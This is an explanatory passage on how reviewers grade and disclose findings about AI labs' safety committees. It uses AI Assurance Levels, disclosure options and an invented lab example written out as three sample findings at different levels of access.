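An assurance level shows readers how much confidence a finding deserves and why. One reviewer may write that a committee met after reading a press release, and another after reading a year of messages. Accountants distinguish "limited" assurance from the stronger "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies, and the table applies them to a safety committee. The last column is a judgement about the four claims and isn't part of their proposal.

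| Level | Length and rough cost | Evidence about the organisation | What it could support about a committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Written statements, an organisation chart, interviews with key staff | It exists; any meeting rests mostly on the lab's word |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Decision records, release checklists, past incidents, interviews across teams | It met and the lab followed its decision, for the releases examined; some evidence of deliberation |
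| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any process or decision, and continuing access to relevant messages | All four claims, unless the lab deceives the auditor with great skill |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, logs that reveal tampering | All four claims, even if the lab tries to deceive the auditors |

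Brundage and colleagues say their cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be ready by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

The levels cover a whole company, including its models and computer hardware. Someone who checks only a safety committee can have excellent evidence about its meetings without having tested any models, so they shouldn't claim AAL-3. They could more accurately say that their evidence about the committee is similar to what AAL-3 requires.

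A high assurance level means the auditor is confident in the finding, whether or not it favors the lab. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A lab that says only "we completed an AAL-2 audit" in a press release therefore leaves out what the auditor found.

The wording of a finding should match the evidence. In the example conclusion for AAL-1, a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. In the example for AAL-2, auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". A reviewer of a committee should avoid the first kind of wording, because someone who had seen no records at all could truthfully write "We found no evidence that the committee failed to meet".

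Even a correct finding can mislead if readers apply it too widely. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for auditing a company's most visible system and missing a riskier one elsewhere. A committee may review the flagship model carefully and never see an internal research model with fewer safeguards, so the finding should name the models it covers. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to list their assumptions and lapse when those stop being true. A new chair, a rewritten framework or a change in who prepares the committee's papers would be good reasons to review the committee again.

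### What to tell the reader

Homewood and colleagues list five options for disclosing a compliance review. The lab could disclose nothing, acknowledge that a review occurred, publish a summary, publish a detailed report with follow-up actions, or give different people different amounts of information. In their minimalist approach, the lab publicly acknowledges the review. In their more ambitious approach, it also publishes the overall result and privately gives selected people a summary. In their comprehensive approach, the public gets the summary and the selected people get detailed results.

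Publishing only the fact that an assessment took place may be worse than silence, because many readers will assume the lab passed. Publishing the overall result is better but can still hide a serious breach. A lab that broke one promise out of 30 might call itself "substantially compliant" even if that promise was to have the committee review its most powerful model.

Private versions of the report are useful too. Homewood and colleagues suggest giving the board and management a detailed report and letting employees read a lightly redacted one under a non-disclosure agreement. Employees know things that the reviewer may have missed. For example, an analyst who reads that the committee "received all test results" may remember a result it didn't receive, and can tell the reviewer or use the lab's channel for raising concerns.

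Whatever the lab chooses, the public version should give readers enough information to judge the finding:

- the committee, the version of the framework and the period that the review covered;
- the trigger events, and who compiled the list;
- the records and interviews the reviewer asked for, and which of them the lab provided;
- each refusal, with the lab's reason, and any records that the lab said never existed or had been lost;
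- who chose the reviewer, who paid and how much, and any other business between them;
- who could edit or redact the report, and whether they did.

Payment belongs on the list even if it had no effect, because readers can't assess a conflict of interest they don't know about. A fixed fee that the lab pays in advance is less worrying than one it pays only after accepting the finished report.

The lab should see the findings before publication so that it can point out mistakes. Brundage and colleagues recommend this as long as the lab can't unduly influence the conclusions. The reviewer could reduce that risk by requiring evidence for any correction and by printing the lab's reply next to any finding the lab disputes.

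### One case, three findings

The invented lab from the earlier examples illustrates how these choices affect a written finding. Its framework states that the Safety Committee will review every major release before launch and record its decision. The lab made 12 major releases last year. In its public report on the June model, the lab says the committee reviewed and approved that model.

A reviewer with only public material could write:

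> We read the Lab's framework, release reports and announcements for last year, and counted 12 major releases. The framework describes the Safety Committee and names its chair, which supports the claim that the committee exists. The Lab says the committee reviewed and approved the June model. We found no independent evidence that the committee met or deliberated, so we could not verify those claims. We cannot tell whether the Lab followed the committee's decision, because the Lab has not published it. We asked for the dates of all 12 reviews, and the Lab declined, citing confidentiality. It never promised to share these dates, so we do not count the refusal against it. A charity paid for this work, and we have no business with the Lab.

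Suppose the lab later agrees that all 12 releases required review, promises to show the reviewer every set of minutes, and provides nine. The finding can then say more, including something unfavourable:

> We read the committee's minutes at the Lab's office and took no copies. We did not see call logs, messages or members' papers, and the Lab did not allow interviews. It blacked out two paragraphs of the June minutes as legal advice. The June minutes list five members, record a request for one more biology test, and approve a release on 10 June if the model passed. This supports the claim that the committee met, but the Lab wrote the minutes and we could not check them against other records. The request for a test is some evidence of deliberation, although the minutes mention no alternative to release. They do not give the test result, so we cannot tell whether the Lab met the committee's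 condition. The Lab gave us no minutes for three releases and no explanation. Because it had promised us every set, we infer that it probably has none for these three, but we do not infer that the committee failed to review them. The Lab paid us a fixed fee in advance and could correct factual errors but not change our conclusions.

Full access allows the reviewer to settle most of what the minutes left open. In this case it helps the lab on the June model and hurts it on two other releases:

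> We examined the committee's files, papers, call logs and messages, and interviewed all five members and six other staff. The Lab withheld only legal advice and listed each passage it withheld. Its independent directors chose us, and it paid us a fixed fee in advance. It corrected two dates in our draft and made no redactions. All five members joined the June call, which lasted 70 minutes. Staff had sent the papers four days earlier, and four members had opened them. Members sent staff 11 written questions and considered limiting the release to a few customers. They told us separately which results would have led them to refuse, and the launch team had prepared for a delay. We conclude that the committee deliberated. The testing team set the pass mark on 4 June, before it ran the biology test, and the model passed on 8 June. The Lab followed the committee's decision and released the version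 it had tested, with the safeguards described in the papers. We checked the other eight sets of minutes against call logs and messages and found no important differences. Of the three releases without minutes, the committee reviewed one through comments on a shared document and recorded its decision there. The chair approved the second alone on the night before launch. Nobody on the committee saw the third until it was public. The Lab therefore broke its framework in two of 12 releases. It accepts this and says that both launches were urgent. We have high confidence in these findings, unless several people worked together to deceive us. They cover last year's 12 releases but not models that the Lab used only internally.
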